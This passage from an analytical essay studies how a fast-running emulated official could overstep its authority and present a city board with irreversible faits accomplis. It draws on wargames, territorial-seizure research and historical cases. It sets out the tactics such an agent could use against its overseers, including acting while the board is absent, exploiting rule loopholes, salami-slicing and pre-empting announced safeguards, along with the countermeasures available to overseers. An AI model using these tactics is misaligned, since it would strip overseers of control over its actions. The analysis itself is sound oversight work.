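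The exercise continued with most of the fleet back in play, but Red soon lost its freedom to act. From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's subordinate, and control increasingly planned each encounter to produce the result it wanted. At one point Blue could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so control had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Van Riper told *Army Times* that a free contest had turned into a scripted exercise.

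The organisers had reasons for their decisions. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) reports that Kernan's main answer on the ship losses was that the whole fleet would probably not have been so close to shore in a real operation. The navy normally fights from over the horizon, out of range of most fire and with room to use its defences. The command also regarded the event as an experiment and had always meant to script much of it. By 29 July Blue had not achieved the conditions it needed to land troops, and the simulated battle had to match a schedule of live events. Staff and computers were also short because some were needed for real operations.

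These are good reasons for putting the ships back, since few organisers would end a $250 million exercise in its first week. But they don't make the rest of the exercise a fair test of Blue's methods, and this was Van Riper's more serious complaint. He warned that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy that could win, and that any assessment should take this into account. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command's own review later acknowledged constraining free play so that Blue would win.

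A shortage of hours doesn't explain Blue's defeat in the opening round very well. Van Riper's report quotes a 15 July assessment that Red aircraft were training in a way consistent with a coordinated strike on a major American ship. If that was the first visible sign, *W* was twelve days, and even the rehearsal gave Blue most of a day. Blue seems to have wrongly expected the fighting to start when its own deadline ran out. Red's slow communications did little harm because Red had planned before the clock started.

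This explanation is partly guesswork, since Van Riper could not see Blue's information during the exercise and had a grievance afterwards. A single round in an imperfect simulation also cannot establish a general rule, and a real attack might have gone differently if Kernan was right about where the ships would have been. But the round is evidence against the assumption that the side with faster communications will act first.

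### Applying this to an emulated official

Red got ahead by preparing early, and an emulated official could do the same. But running faster does not bring it news any sooner. At *s* = 60, the official waits two and a half subjective days for each hourly report. Suppose it hears at nine o'clock that a buyer is interested in the warehouse, and works on the terms until noon. If the buyer lost interest at ten past nine, the official has wasted seven and a half subjective days.

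Stale information does more harm on some subjects than on others. A buyer's intentions may change within minutes, but the board's membership, legal powers and working habits will hardly change over a weekend. The official could spend the weekend studying the board's behaviour with Friday's information and still be right on Monday. The overseers are therefore among the subjects on which extra thinking helps the official most. They can reduce this advantage by checking at irregular times and by not letting the official know everything they can see.

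Boyd observed in his slides that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of command, where there are more events to consider. He did not want senior commanders to try to match their subordinates' speed. He admired the German practice of treating a mission as a kind of contract, in which the superior set the goal and the subordinate chose how to achieve it. The subordinate could object if the task was unrealistic. A board could supervise a fast official in the same way, by agreeing on aims and limits without following each decision.

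However, the practice depended on a shared outlook. Boyd quotes the German general Günther Blumentritt, who attributed this outlook to officers receiving exactly the same training over long years of peace. An emulated official might share its overseers' outlook when appointed, but at *s* = 60 it would live through sixty years in their first year together, and nobody knows how much of that shared outlook would remain.

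Overseers are also under less pressure to react than a battlefield enemy. Boyd wanted to present his adversary with events it had to react to in order to survive, but a board seldom has to answer each of an official's moves. It can suspend the official's authority, freeze the accounts and take a week to find out what happened, whereas a navy under attack can't make the enemy fleet stop while it investigates. An official would also have little to gain from causing the panic Boyd hoped for, because a frightened board would probably stop everything.

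In some respects the overseers are more like the control group in Millennium Challenge than like Blue. They can void a contract or cancel an appointment, much as the control group put Blue's sunken ships back in the water. But they can't undo the demolition of a building this way. The control group could restore the fleet only because its losses were simulated.

Control's experience also shows the risk of making rules in a hurry. It restricted what Red could do at night, then revised the restrictions on both 28 and 29 July. According to Van Riper's report, this confused some participants and gave Blue an advantage in certain situations. A board that rewrites its rules during a dispute would confuse its own staff in the same way, while a fast official would have ample time to study the new wording. If the board settles its rules before the appointment, it avoids this problem and can also make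 some decisions in advance, which shortens *R*.

The most useful of these may be a power to suspend the official without notice. Blue announced its deadline about two days ahead, and Red used the time to strike first. If a board announces on Wednesday that the official will lose its power to sign contracts on Friday, an official at *s* = 60 has four months to sign them. Suspending the official at the moment of the announcement would leave it no time to do so.

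## Judging when a fait accompli would tempt the official

An official's head start over the board is dangerous only if the official wants to use it. Many of the acts it could finish before the board responds would gain it nothing or get it removed from its post. To find the tempting ones, overseers can ask how they would respond to a completed act, and then whether an official that expected this response would go ahead.

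### The overseers' choice

Overseers have reason to reverse an act when the harm they would prevent exceeds the cost of reversing it. Suppose the city's official leases a car park to a contractor without permission, and the board expects the lease to cause $100,000 of harm. If cancelling the lease costs $40,000, the city is $60,000 better off cancelling it. If cancelling costs $120,000, the city is better off keeping the lease. If the contractor has already done $70,000 of the damage, cancelling would prevent only the remaining $30,000, so it is no longer worth paying $40,000 to cancel.

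The reversal cost may also rise while the board deliberates, as with the records agency's contract. If it starts at 40 when the official signs the lease and grows by 1 an hour, it reaches 100, the point of no return, after *W* = 60 hours. A board that takes its usual 72 hours would face a cost of 112 and let the lease stand, but a board whose duty officer cuts *R* to 48 hours would pay 88 and cancel. If the official makes the cost rise by 2 an hour, *W* falls to 30 hours and both boards are too late.

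States that have lost territory face a similar choice between trying to retake it at once and waiting for a better moment. The National Interest's *South China Sea* argues that the decision depends on how valuable the territory is and how visible the seizure was. Waiting seldom helps a board when the official's action gets harder to reverse with time, but visibility probably matters as much to a board as to a state. Board members can accept a quiet loss without embarrassment, so an official who hopes they will accept one has a reason to avoid publicity.

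### The official's choice

Let *p* be the chance, as the official sees it, that the overseers will let the act stand. If they do, it keeps the gain. If they reverse the act, it suffers a penalty. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × penalty.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the two sides are equal at *p* = 0.75, so the official can expect to gain only if the chance of acceptance is above 75 per cent. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A penalty of 90 would raise it to 0.9, and a penalty of 5 would lower it to a third. If the board reverses the act but forgives the official, the penalty is zero and any chance of success is worth taking.

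When the official estimates *p*, it is predicting what the board will choose. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, describes an earlier model by the political scientist James Fearon in which both sides know each other's strength and resolve. The dissatisfied state seizes slightly less than its rival would fight for, and the rival gives way. An official that knew the board's figures could do the same by choosing an act that does 39 units of harm but costs 40 to reverse. Overseers therefore have some reason to keep their estimates private, though an official that has to guess may overestimate what they will tolerate and act when it should not.

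Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, proposes that a state deciding when to seize territory weighs how likely war is, how much a war would harm it and how likely it is to win. An official could likewise separate the chance that the board will object from the chance that its objection will succeed. Colas also thinks that a state which never presses its claim to a disputed territory suggests to others that the territory matters little to it. Similarly, a board that has let ten unauthorised leases pass suggests to its official that such leases matter little to it.

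The official's rule holds only if the official escapes punishment when the act stands. Overseers can change this by deciding separately what to do about the lease and the official. If they keep the lease but always impose the penalty of 30, the official ends up 20 worse off even when the act succeeds.

However, no penalty works well against strong conviction, because the gain is whatever the official thinks the act is worth, including benefits to other people. If it believes that an unauthorised clinic will save many lives and values this at 1,000, a penalty of 30 deters it only when *p* is below about 3 per cent. Overseers who choose an official for its conscience should take particular care to find out, before appointing it, which causes it would break a rule for.

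### Why the official might not ask first

An official that wants something from its overseers can usually ask for it instead of taking it. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar modeled the equivalent choice for states in "A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli" (2016). In his model, a satisfied state and a dissatisfied one dispute something divisible, such as territory. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize a share. After a seizure, the other state must accept the new division or risk escalation to restore the old one. Hastey notes that the balance of power between them stays fixed throughout.

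Seizures are hard to explain in such a world. A seizure takes effort and may start a war, so both states would do better if the satisfied one handed over what its rival could take anyway.

In one of Tarar's explanations, the satisfied state may offer too little because it doubts that its rival could carry out a seizure. Suppose the official wants control of a reserve fund and could move 30 per cent of it before the board reacted. The board thinks any attempt would fail, so it offers only 10 per cent. The official could show that it would succeed by explaining how it would move the money, but the board would then block that method and have no reason to offer more.

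His other explanation is the advantage of acting before the defender prepares. Van Jackson, writing in War on the Rocks in 2016, summarises this as a commitment problem, in which the challenger doesn't believe the defender will refrain from preparations that would make a later seizure harder or impossible. In the city, an official who asks for wider power over leases reveals that aim to the board. The board may tighten the signing rules while it considers the request, and if it then refuses, the official has also lost the chance to act without permission. The board could promise not to tighten the rules, but after reading the request it might think it prudent to break that promise.

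This argument suggests that a fair way to ask permission is itself a safeguard. If an official would gain 10 from approval and has an even chance of getting it, asking is worth 5. Acting without permission must now be worth more than 5, which raises the threshold for *p* from 0.75 to 0.875. But if the board takes 72 hours to reply, an official at *s* = 60 experiences a 180-day wait. If that wait reduces the value of asking to 1, the threshold falls to 0.775. Asking must also be safe, so the board should not treat a request as evidence of bad intentions.

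Tarar's model is about armed states, but some faits accomplis involve no fighting or threats. War on the Rocks mentions Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a single decisive act by the Egyptian government that resembles what an official could do by signing a document.

### How the burden passes to the overseers

A state that suffers a fait accompli has to start the next confrontation itself. Before the seizure it only had to deter its rival from moving, but now it has to compel the rival to give something back. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing describe this in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) as an exchange of roles between defender and challenger. Ugaki (2021), in *国際政治における既成事実化とは何か* ("What is a fait accompli in international politics?"), finds the idea in Henry Kissinger's work as early as 1961.

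Compelling is usually harder than deterring because, as Ugaki explains, the challenger has already accepted the risks and likely losses and has committed money, people or troops. The defender could offer something in return for the territory, but this would look like rewarding a thief. The challenger's one weakness is that people tend to value what they have lost more than an equal gain, so a larger seizure makes the defender harder to restrain.

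Signing the city lease shifted the burden of justification from the official to the board, which must now defend cancelling it, perhaps to a court and to residents who like the new arrangement. Board members may be blamed for disruption that the official caused, and they may need its help to unwind terms that only the official has read closely. A rule that unauthorised leases lapse unless the board confirms them would put the burden back on the official, because the board could end the lease by doing nothing.

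Ugaki also argues that a fait accompli is established only when both the victim and the international community acquiesce. The city's auditor, its bank and the courts have a role similar to the international community's. If any of them can refuse to recognise an unauthorised lease, the official has to consider their reactions too, and *p* is lower than it would be if it depended only on the board's patience.

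### Salami tactics

*Salami Tactics* (2021), by Richard Maass, models a series of small seizures. A state first decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to accept it or retaliate. The rival should accept when the harm it would suffer by retaliating outweighs the present and future influence it expects to save. Maass derives five conditions that favour the tactic and illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain, completed by treaty in 1819.

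| Condition | Florida | The city's official |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is costly | War threatened Spain's collapsing empire | The city depends on the official's daily work |
| Reversal is unlikely | Andrew Jackson's army left Spain with one fort | The previous tenant has moved away |
| The act is cheap | One American agent and local rebels began the work | A lease needs one signature |
| The rival has little fear of more | Presidents disowned the intruders and offered a firm border | The official calls the lease an exception |
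| The state expects more gains | Baton Rouge in 1810, Mobile in 1813, then the rest | One lease creates a reason for the next |

Maass chose the Florida case and a second case, on Russia, Georgia and Ukraine, because they suited the model. They show how its conditions work but cannot test whether those conditions generally lead to success. But the American presidents' denials have a close parallel in a city, where an official could blame a contractor for starting work too soon and then treat the work as a reason to approve it.

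The model corrects the overseers' simple rule by adding expected future harm. The lease does 100 of harm and costs 120 to cancel. If accepting it would create a 50 per cent chance of another act that does 50 of harm, the expected future harm is 25. The total harm is then 125, which is more than the cost of cancelling, so the board should cancel after all.

Boards can also go wrong by judging each small act alone. Suppose each of ten leases does 10 of harm and costs 12 to cancel, of which 9 goes on convening the board and taking legal advice. No single lease is worth cancelling, but together they do 100 of harm, and the board could cancel them all for 39 because it would pay the 9 only once. A monthly review of minor acts might therefore catch harm that the board would miss by judging sixty decisions a day separately, provided the reversal costs had not grown too much by then.

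In a second scenario in *Salami Tactics*, a state expects retaliation and goes ahead anyway, because its gains are large and its rival is unlikely to reverse them. Maass applies this to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, which was almost certain to bring sanctions. A board that punishes an act but does not reverse it could likewise fail to deter an official that values the result more than it fears the penalty.

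Small gains can also change the balance of power. Fearon analysed a game with no fixed end in which one state repeatedly imposes a new division of territory, and each division affects the odds in any later war. An official that gained control of the payroll in one step would likewise be harder to dismiss at the next.

### Growing power and secret preparation

Hastey extends this kind of model to a rising state and a declining one. In each round, the declining state may attack or offer a concession. The rising state may then accept the offer, attack, or seize territory at some loss to itself. If it seizes territory, the declining state either accepts this or fights.

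In a single round, the balance of power affects how large a seizure the declining state will tolerate. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war for it. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, but if it suffered losses worth 0.2 in the war, its expected value from fighting would be 0.5. It should therefore accept any seizure that leaves it with at least half the territory. If the rising state's chance grows to 40 per cent, the declining state should settle for 0.4.

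Hastey finds that even a modest shift in power can lead to faits accomplis if they are easy enough to carry out, well before the two sides are equal. The option of seizing territory also makes the declining state more likely to start a preventive war, since waiting becomes less attractive. An official's power may grow similarly as more of the city's systems come to depend on it. Overseers who plan to reconsider its role "if it becomes too powerful" may by then tolerate more power than they would now. They would do better to set the limits of its role while it is still easy to dismiss.

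In "Known Unknowns" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that can invest in weapons that would suddenly shift power in its favour, and a rival that can attack first. The threat of attack deters the state if the rival can see the investment, but if the state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present the new balance as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes when the target has no such weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

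An official that prepares for 150 subjective days over a weekend could put its overseers in the rival's position. They might suspend it because they couldn't tell whether it was planning a fait accompli, even if it wasn't. In the model, mistaken preventive attacks become more likely as preventive attacks become more effective, and suspending an official is far easier than invading a country. A mistaken suspension would also do less damage, because a paused emulation experiences no delay and can resume where it stopped. Still, an honest official has good reason to want its drafts logged, since the log may be its best defence against being suspended by mistake.

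### Where overseers differ from rival states

Overseers can remove an official, cut its computing time or withdraw its authority, whereas states cannot dismiss each other. These penalties can be much larger than the gain, which may push the threshold for *p* close to 1. But overseers must be willing to impose them. If replacing the official would disrupt the city for a year, the official may doubt that a board would do so over a car park. Temporarily withdrawing one power might deter it better, because the board could carry out that threat with less disruption.

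Dismissal also stops deterring an official that expects to be dismissed anyway. If a new board has promised to replace it, most of the penalty is gone, and even a small chance that the fait accompli will be accepted may be enough to tempt it. The same problem arises at the end of a fixed term, unless the overseers can still affect something the official cares about, such as a future appointment.

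The official and its overseers also deal with each other constantly, whereas a territorial dispute may reach a crisis only once in a generation. This makes being caught worse for the official, since overseers who no longer trust it may refuse all its later requests. It also makes a series of small acts riskier than each act appears. If the board independently accepts each act with probability 0.9, the chance that it accepts ten in a row is only about 35 per cent, so an official that would be dismissed at the first refusal should hesitate to begin.

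But the official also learns from repeated dealings what the board will accept. After a few hundred decisions it may know that members rarely object to anything under $50,000, or that they dislike meeting in August. The chance of acceptance then rises from 0.9 towards 1 for the acts it chooses, so a long series becomes less risky. Occasional close reviews of randomly chosen routine acts would make that knowledge less reliable.

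### Announcing a safeguard before it starts

In Tarar's second explanation, a challenger acts early because it expects the defender to prepare. If this is right, overseers who announce a future safeguard can give the official a reason to act before the safeguard begins.

Suppose the official has a plan with the same gain of 10 and penalty of 30. Today *p* is 0.8, so acting is worth 8 − 6 = 2. After another month of preparation, *p* would be 0.9 and acting would be worth 9 − 3 = 6. The official waits, and during that month the board might discover the plan or the official might reconsider. Then the board announces a new check that starts in two weeks and would reduce *p* to 0.5. Acting after that would be worth 5 − 15 = −10, while dropping the plan would be worth 0, so the official would drop it.

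| | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard announced | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguard starts in two weeks | 2 | 0 |

The announcement makes acting at once the official's best choice. It would not do so if *p* were 0.7 today, because acting now would be worth −2 and giving up would be better. The danger is that an official that already finds the act worthwhile, but has been holding back, will now go ahead. An official that was planning to ask permission may also hurry if the new rule removes the procedure for asking.

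The same logic appears in research on war. Powell (2006) traces both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks to large, rapid shifts in power. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain his point about first strikes, a state can use the advantage of striking first or let it pass to its opponent. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) gives as an example of preventive war Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, which came before Egypt could absorb a large new supply of arms. Altman, in slides for NSI (2018), warns that deploying a tripwire, though defensive, can be a provocation.

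A high speedup factor makes the notice period more dangerous. A human official needs 42 days to sell the warehouse and could not finish within 30 days' notice, but the city's emulated official needs less than three days. A notice period that was harmless for a century of human officials would give this one enough time to complete the sale.

Cities often have to give notice of new rules, and a board can't always keep a plan secret. The official may learn of a planned safeguard from an agenda item or a software supplier's price quote. If the overseers' power to suspend the official without notice also lets them suspend particular kinds of act, they can freeze the affected kinds as soon as they propose the safeguard. They can then debate it for a month without giving the official that time to act before it takes effect.

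## What a century of territorial seizures shows

Whether an official would gain from a fait accompli depends on *p*, the chance that its overseers will let the act stand, and no board has yet dealt with an emulated official. States, however, have often done something similar by seizing land from one another. The political scientist Dan Altman has spent more than ten years collecting such cases, and his work is the best available guide to how often these gambles succeed and where they go wrong.

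### How Altman counted land grabs

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, uses "land grab" to mean a fait accompli in which one state takes a small part of another's territory. He classes attempts to conquer whole states, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, as brute force, and Czechoslovakia's loss of the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938 as coercion. To find land grabs, he drew on existing datasets of crises, militarised disputes and territorial changes, and added his own historical research.

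A preprint of Altman's article "By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion" (2017) counts 105 land grabs between 1918 and 2015, and 12 cases in which a state ceded territory under threat. The published article covers one more year and has totals of 112 and 13, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). In both versions, land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by nearly nine to one. The true gap may be smaller, because Altman counts only public threats, and some states probably ceded territory under private ones.

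In the preprint, 28 of the 105 land grabs were immediate retaliation by the state that had just lost territory. The other 77 were first seizures.

| Result of the first seizure | Cases out of 77 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A war followed | 28 | 36% |
| The challenger held the land when the dispute ended | 52 | 68% |
| The challenger held the land without a break for ten years | 42 | 55% |

These results overlap, since a state can fight a war and still keep what it took.

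With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the city's official needed *p* to be above 0.75. If *p* were 68 per cent, the act would be worth the risk only if the penalty were below about 21. If the official cared only about gains that lasted ten years, the penalty would have to be below 12. But the table covers only seizures that governments thought worth attempting. They presumably avoided many others because they expected a fight, so a state that picked its targets at random would have done worse. An official could be even more selective, because it has thousands of possible acts and plenty of time to compare them.

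More than a third of these attempts to seize territory led to the war that the challenger had hoped to avoid. That doesn't prove that those challengers miscalculated, because a government might have correctly put the risk at one in three, accepted it and been unlucky.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (May 2026) extends the data to 2024. It draws on 175 attempts at conquest, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement from Dartmouth's Dickey Center. This total seems to include attempts to take whole countries, so the rise from 105 to 175 does not mean that land grabs have become more common. The book concludes that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures continue, and that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945.

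### Small places and unclear borders

Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied large areas. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that they now more often take a small area, increasingly one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and try to avoid a war. Seizures of these small, ungarrisoned places have not declined, although other scholars credit the decline of conquest to a norm against changing borders by force. Altman concludes that states avoid acts likely to cause a war more than they avoid taking land. A city's general rule against exceeding one's authority might have a similar weakness. It could work much better against large acts, which would bring an immediate confrontation, than against small ones.

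Unclear ownership seems to matter as well as size. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island between two countries or an ambiguous border. He argues that a state can take such places with less risk of war, which makes seizures more likely. The two-thirds figure does not establish this by itself. States mostly quarrel over places whose ownership is unclear, so most seizures might happen there even if the ambiguity did not encourage them.

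Altman supports his argument with studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis. In both, he finds states looking for gaps in their opponent's red lines, the limits it had threatened to defend, so that they could gain ground without openly firing on it. When Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into the western half of Berlin, the Western allies supplied it by air, and the Soviets could have stopped the aircraft only by attacking them. An official could look for similar gaps in a board's rules. If the rules require approval for any sale of land, it could instead grant a 99-year lease, which breaks no rule and gives the tenant nearly everything a buyer would get.

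The risk of war also varies widely with the setting. Altman's slides count 36 island seizures since 1918, some of them repeats, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war. If this count is roughly comparable with the preprint's, nearly all the wars in the table followed seizures of other territory. No outside state fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the island cases. Boards should therefore be careful about relying on outsiders to stop their official. A bank risks far less by refusing a payment than a navy does by going to war, but the bank would be a more dependable check if its contract with the city required it to refuse.

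Some places are undefended for only part of the year. Altman suggests that China could occupy islands in the South China Sea when severe weather forces their occupants to leave. In 1999, Pakistani troops did something similar at Kargil, in Kashmir, by moving into mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. India discovered them in May and spent more than two months fighting to recover the heights. Altman counts this as one of only two times that nuclear powers had fought each other as of 2018. A board that does not meet in August gives the emulated official it oversees a similar opportunity to act in its absence every year.

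### Motives other than the territory

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the land's material or ethnic value largely cannot explain why states have tried to seize such small places since 1945. They argue that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it. They believe many attempts begin with military officers who want promotion or political office, especially in countries where the military has more political power.

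Insecure leaders may also take worse risks. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation whose case studies include the Falklands dispute, reports statistical evidence that domestic turbulence leads to land grabs. It also finds that states make seizures that are more likely to escalate when one side knows more than the other and a leader is at high risk of overthrow.

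These findings complicate the idea that an official hoping for acceptance will avoid publicity. If it wants to impress a future employer, or to show residents what it could do with fewer restrictions, it gains more from being noticed. An official whose reappointment is in doubt may value a successful car park far above the $100,000 at stake for the city, and overseers who base the penalty on the property's value will set it too low. Overseers can reduce this motive by refusing to give credit for results the official obtained without permission, even when they keep the results. This may be hard if the car park is popular.

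Like Altman and Lee's officers, the official's deputies and contractors have careers of their own, and one of them might start something unauthorised and leave the official to defend it. Overseers who examine only the official's motives would miss this risk.

### The Falklands in 1982 and Crimea in 2014

Argentina had long claimed the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the naval ship that patrolled the area, which suggested that Britain was losing interest in the islands. On 19 March 1982 Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, another British island, and raised their country's flag. On the evening of 31 March, ministers in London learned that Argentina would probably invade the Falklands in two days. Argentina invaded on 2 April, and the governor, who had fewer than a hundred marines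 and sailors, surrendered the same morning.

Britain could do nothing to prevent this in two days. The main ships of its task force sailed from 5 April and had to travel about 8,000 miles. British troops landed on the islands on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. The war killed more than 900 people. Britain's response time, *R*, was 75 days from the warning on 31 March, while Argentina took the islands in less than two. The Argentine landing was not a point of no return, because Britain could still reverse it and proved willing to fight a war to do so, but a board that compared only those two figures might have given up.

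In *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, Kofman (2020) treats Argentina's seizure of the Falklands as a classic case of leaders who believed the other side would not fight. Argentina did not expect the British navy to come, he writes, and arguably the navy didn't expect it either. More time to think might not have helped Argentina much, because British ministers had not yet decided what they would do. An emulated official that spends months of subjective time predicting its board's response has the same difficulty if the board has never considered the question.

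Russia's seizure of Crimea went differently at nearly every step. The peninsula belonged to Ukraine, but an agreement let Russia base its Black Sea Fleet there, so thousands of Russian military personnel were already legally present. In late February 2014, Ukraine's president fled Kyiv after months of protests. On 26 February, Russia announced a large military exercise near Ukraine. Before dawn the next day, armed men without insignia occupied Crimea's regional parliament. Russia denied that they were its soldiers. Over the following days, similar groups took control of airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases.

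Ukraine's new leaders could at least decide quickly. Their security council met on 28 February, and according to minutes released two years later, the acting defence minister thought Ukraine could assemble about 5,000 troops fit for combat. The members feared a wider invasion, and nearly all opposed declaring martial law. Crimea held a referendum under Russian control on 16 March, and Russia signed a treaty of annexation on 18 March, 19 days after the seizure of the parliament. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, but Russia kept Crimea.

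Ukraine decided how to respond within about a day and lost its territory, while Britain needed 75 days to recover its own. If the speed of the response had decided the outcomes, they would have been reversed. But Ukraine's choice was constrained, because its neighbour was much stronger, already had forces in place and could have taken far more. Two cases chosen for their contrast can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Still, a board dealing with its own official is usually closer to Britain's position, since it has much more power than the official if it decides to use it.

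Crimea also shows how partial authority can obscure the first sign of a seizure. An agreement allowed Russia to keep troops on the peninsula, so their presence alone was not proof of a seizure, and observers had to establish which movements the agreement allowed. The board's staff would face a similar problem with an official that has a general power to manage property. If it signed a lease at midnight, they would have to work out whether the lease was ordinary management before they could tell the board that anything was wrong.

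### What the counts leave out

The most successful seizures may be missing from Altman's data. If soldiers occupied an empty valley and nobody objected, the event might never appear in a dataset of crises or disputes. Only 23 missing successes would raise the success rate from 68 per cent to 75 per cent (75 of 100 cases), the official's threshold in the city example. The data also omit governments that considered a seizure and decided against it, so they can't show how many seizures a garrison or a clear warning prevented.

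The land grabs Altman counts are also only one kind of fait accompli. *Salami Tactics* includes building fortifications and widening patrol routes, and Kofman mentions the Russian troops who occupied Pristina airport in 1999 before the international peacekeeping force for Kosovo arrived. The troops gained a useful position without claiming any territory. An official might do something similar by becoming the only one who can approve access to the city's software. Altman's figures don't measure how often faits accomplis like these succeed.

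Kofman objects for a different reason, that American defence planners misapply the term. They use it for a Russian conquest of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, completed before the United States could intervene. Kofman points out that the countries under attack would certainly fight, so these would be wars rather than limited gambles on the victim's acceptance. He argues that real cases mostly involve small islands, mountains and disputed borders, and that Crimea was unusual for its size. He thinks planners wrongly infer a rival's intentions from what its weapons can do, when a fait accompli depends much more on how the challenger values the territory and whether it expects a fight.

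Overseers could make the same mistake by inferring an emulated official's intentions from its speed. If the official tried to take over the entire city government, the attempt would resemble the invasions Kofman describes, since the official could hardly expect the board to let the result stand. Overseers may still need to guard against a takeover, but they can learn almost nothing about its likelihood from the success rate of land grabs.

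Russia's later conduct partly supports Kofman's distinction. Altman (2021) wrote in *The Future of Conquest* that conquest today looks like what Russia did in Crimea. Five months later, Russia invaded Ukraine on a far larger scale. The National Interest had judged in 2018 that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had sought Kyiv instead of just Crimea, and Ukraine did fight in 2022. But the invasion also shows that a state that usually makes small seizures may attempt a large one. Overseers who have accepted a series of minor acts should not assume that the next will be minor too.

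### Using the findings for an official

The research on grey areas is the part that overseers can apply most directly. Before appointing the official, they can look for small, useful acts that its terms of appointment neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid, such as signing long leases or temporarily using reserves. After the appointment, they can record each time staff have to ask whether the official has the authority to act. Answering these questions every month would let the board reduce the number of grey areas and shorten the 18 hours that staff need to understand a new act.

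They can also make it harder to act where nobody is watching. Kofman recommends Sweden's approach on the Baltic island of Gotland, where a small force shows that Sweden values the island and that an invader would meet resistance. A city could similarly require a named employee to countersign every long lease, including in August. But the marines on the Falklands did not deter Argentina, so this may fail if the official does not believe the board will support the employee.

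The territorial cases are weaker evidence about response times. Many seizures succeeded because the victim chose to accept them, but this partly follows from Altman's definition of a fait accompli, which requires that the victim can still fight back and so would exclude most cases where it no longer could. Britain's recovery of the Falklands does show that a slow response can work when the loss is reversible. For an act that can be undone, such as an unauthorised lease but not a demolition, the board's willingness to reverse it may therefore matter more than cutting *R* from 72 hours to 48.

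Even a successful reversal can bring losses. Britain lost 255 servicemen in recovering the islands, and a city would pay $40,000 to cancel the car park lease even if the official had been foolish to sign it. A board can make such mistakes less likely by announcing that it will cancel unauthorised leases.

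## Cases in which overseers were outrun

Britain could fight Argentina but had no authority over it, whereas a city board can give orders to its official. The closest precedents are therefore cases in which somebody acted before a superior, a regulator or a court managed to stop them. Four of the seven cases below involve human officials, who thought no faster than their overseers, and the other three involve software.

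### The Kwantung Army at Mukden

In 1931 the Kwantung Army guarded Japan's railway and leased land in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Two of its staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, planned to seize the whole region, while the cabinet in Tokyo preferred to negotiate with China. By mid-September Japanese diplomats in Mukden, now Shenyang, were reporting signs of a plot, and the war minister sent a major general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to restrain the army. The plotters heard about his mission and brought their plan forward by ten days, to 18 September. When Tatekawa arrived that evening, they took him to a restaurant. Historians suspect that he sympathised with them and was in no hurry to deliver his message.

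At about 10:20 that night the officers' men set off a small explosion beside the railway. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks and held the city by morning. The cabinet met on 19 September, about twelve hours after the explosion, and decided that the fighting must not spread. Twelve hours after an event, the city board in the earlier example would still have been waiting for its staff to explain what had happened.

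The decision had little effect. On 21 September the Kwantung Army advanced to the city of Jilin, and Japan's army in Korea sent troops across the border to help it without the emperor's permission, which the law required. The cabinet could have refused to pay for these troops, but on 22 September it accepted the crossing and agreed to fund it. That is probably the best date for the point of no return, though a historian could defend others. The army took most of Manchuria within five months, and Japan controlled the region until the Soviet invasion of 1945.

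If the diplomats' reports were the first visible sign, the cabinet had about a week to act. It used the time fairly well but still failed, because it could not get its decision carried out. Under Japan's constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and army leaders took this to mean that the cabinet had no say in operations. A war minister could also bring down a cabinet by resigning. Many newspapers supported the army, and in October a group of officers planned a coup in Tokyo. The ringleaders received only light punishment. The cabinet fell in December.

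Like the safeguard that a board announces two weeks before it starts, Tatekawa's mission gave people who already had a plan a reason to act at once. The army's leniency afterwards also had consequences. The army promoted Ishiwara, and by 1935 he was directing operations at the General Staff in Tokyo. When he tried in 1936 to stop the Kwantung Army from pushing into Inner Mongolia, one of its officers reportedly answered that they were only following his example.

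A city board may have the same weakness if the official's own staff relay its orders to the bank. The board could test for this before the official's appointment by sending a harmless order and checking who obeys it.

### Meigs Field

Richard M. Daley, the mayor of Chicago, had wanted for years to replace Meigs Field, a small lakeside airport, with a park. A 2001 compromise would have kept the airport open for another 25 years, but Congress did not pass the legislation the deal required. Late on Sunday 30 March 2003, contractors working for the city drove onto the airfield under police escort and gouged large crosses into its only runway, which was unusable by morning. The work stranded sixteen parked aircraft and forced controllers to divert an inbound flight.

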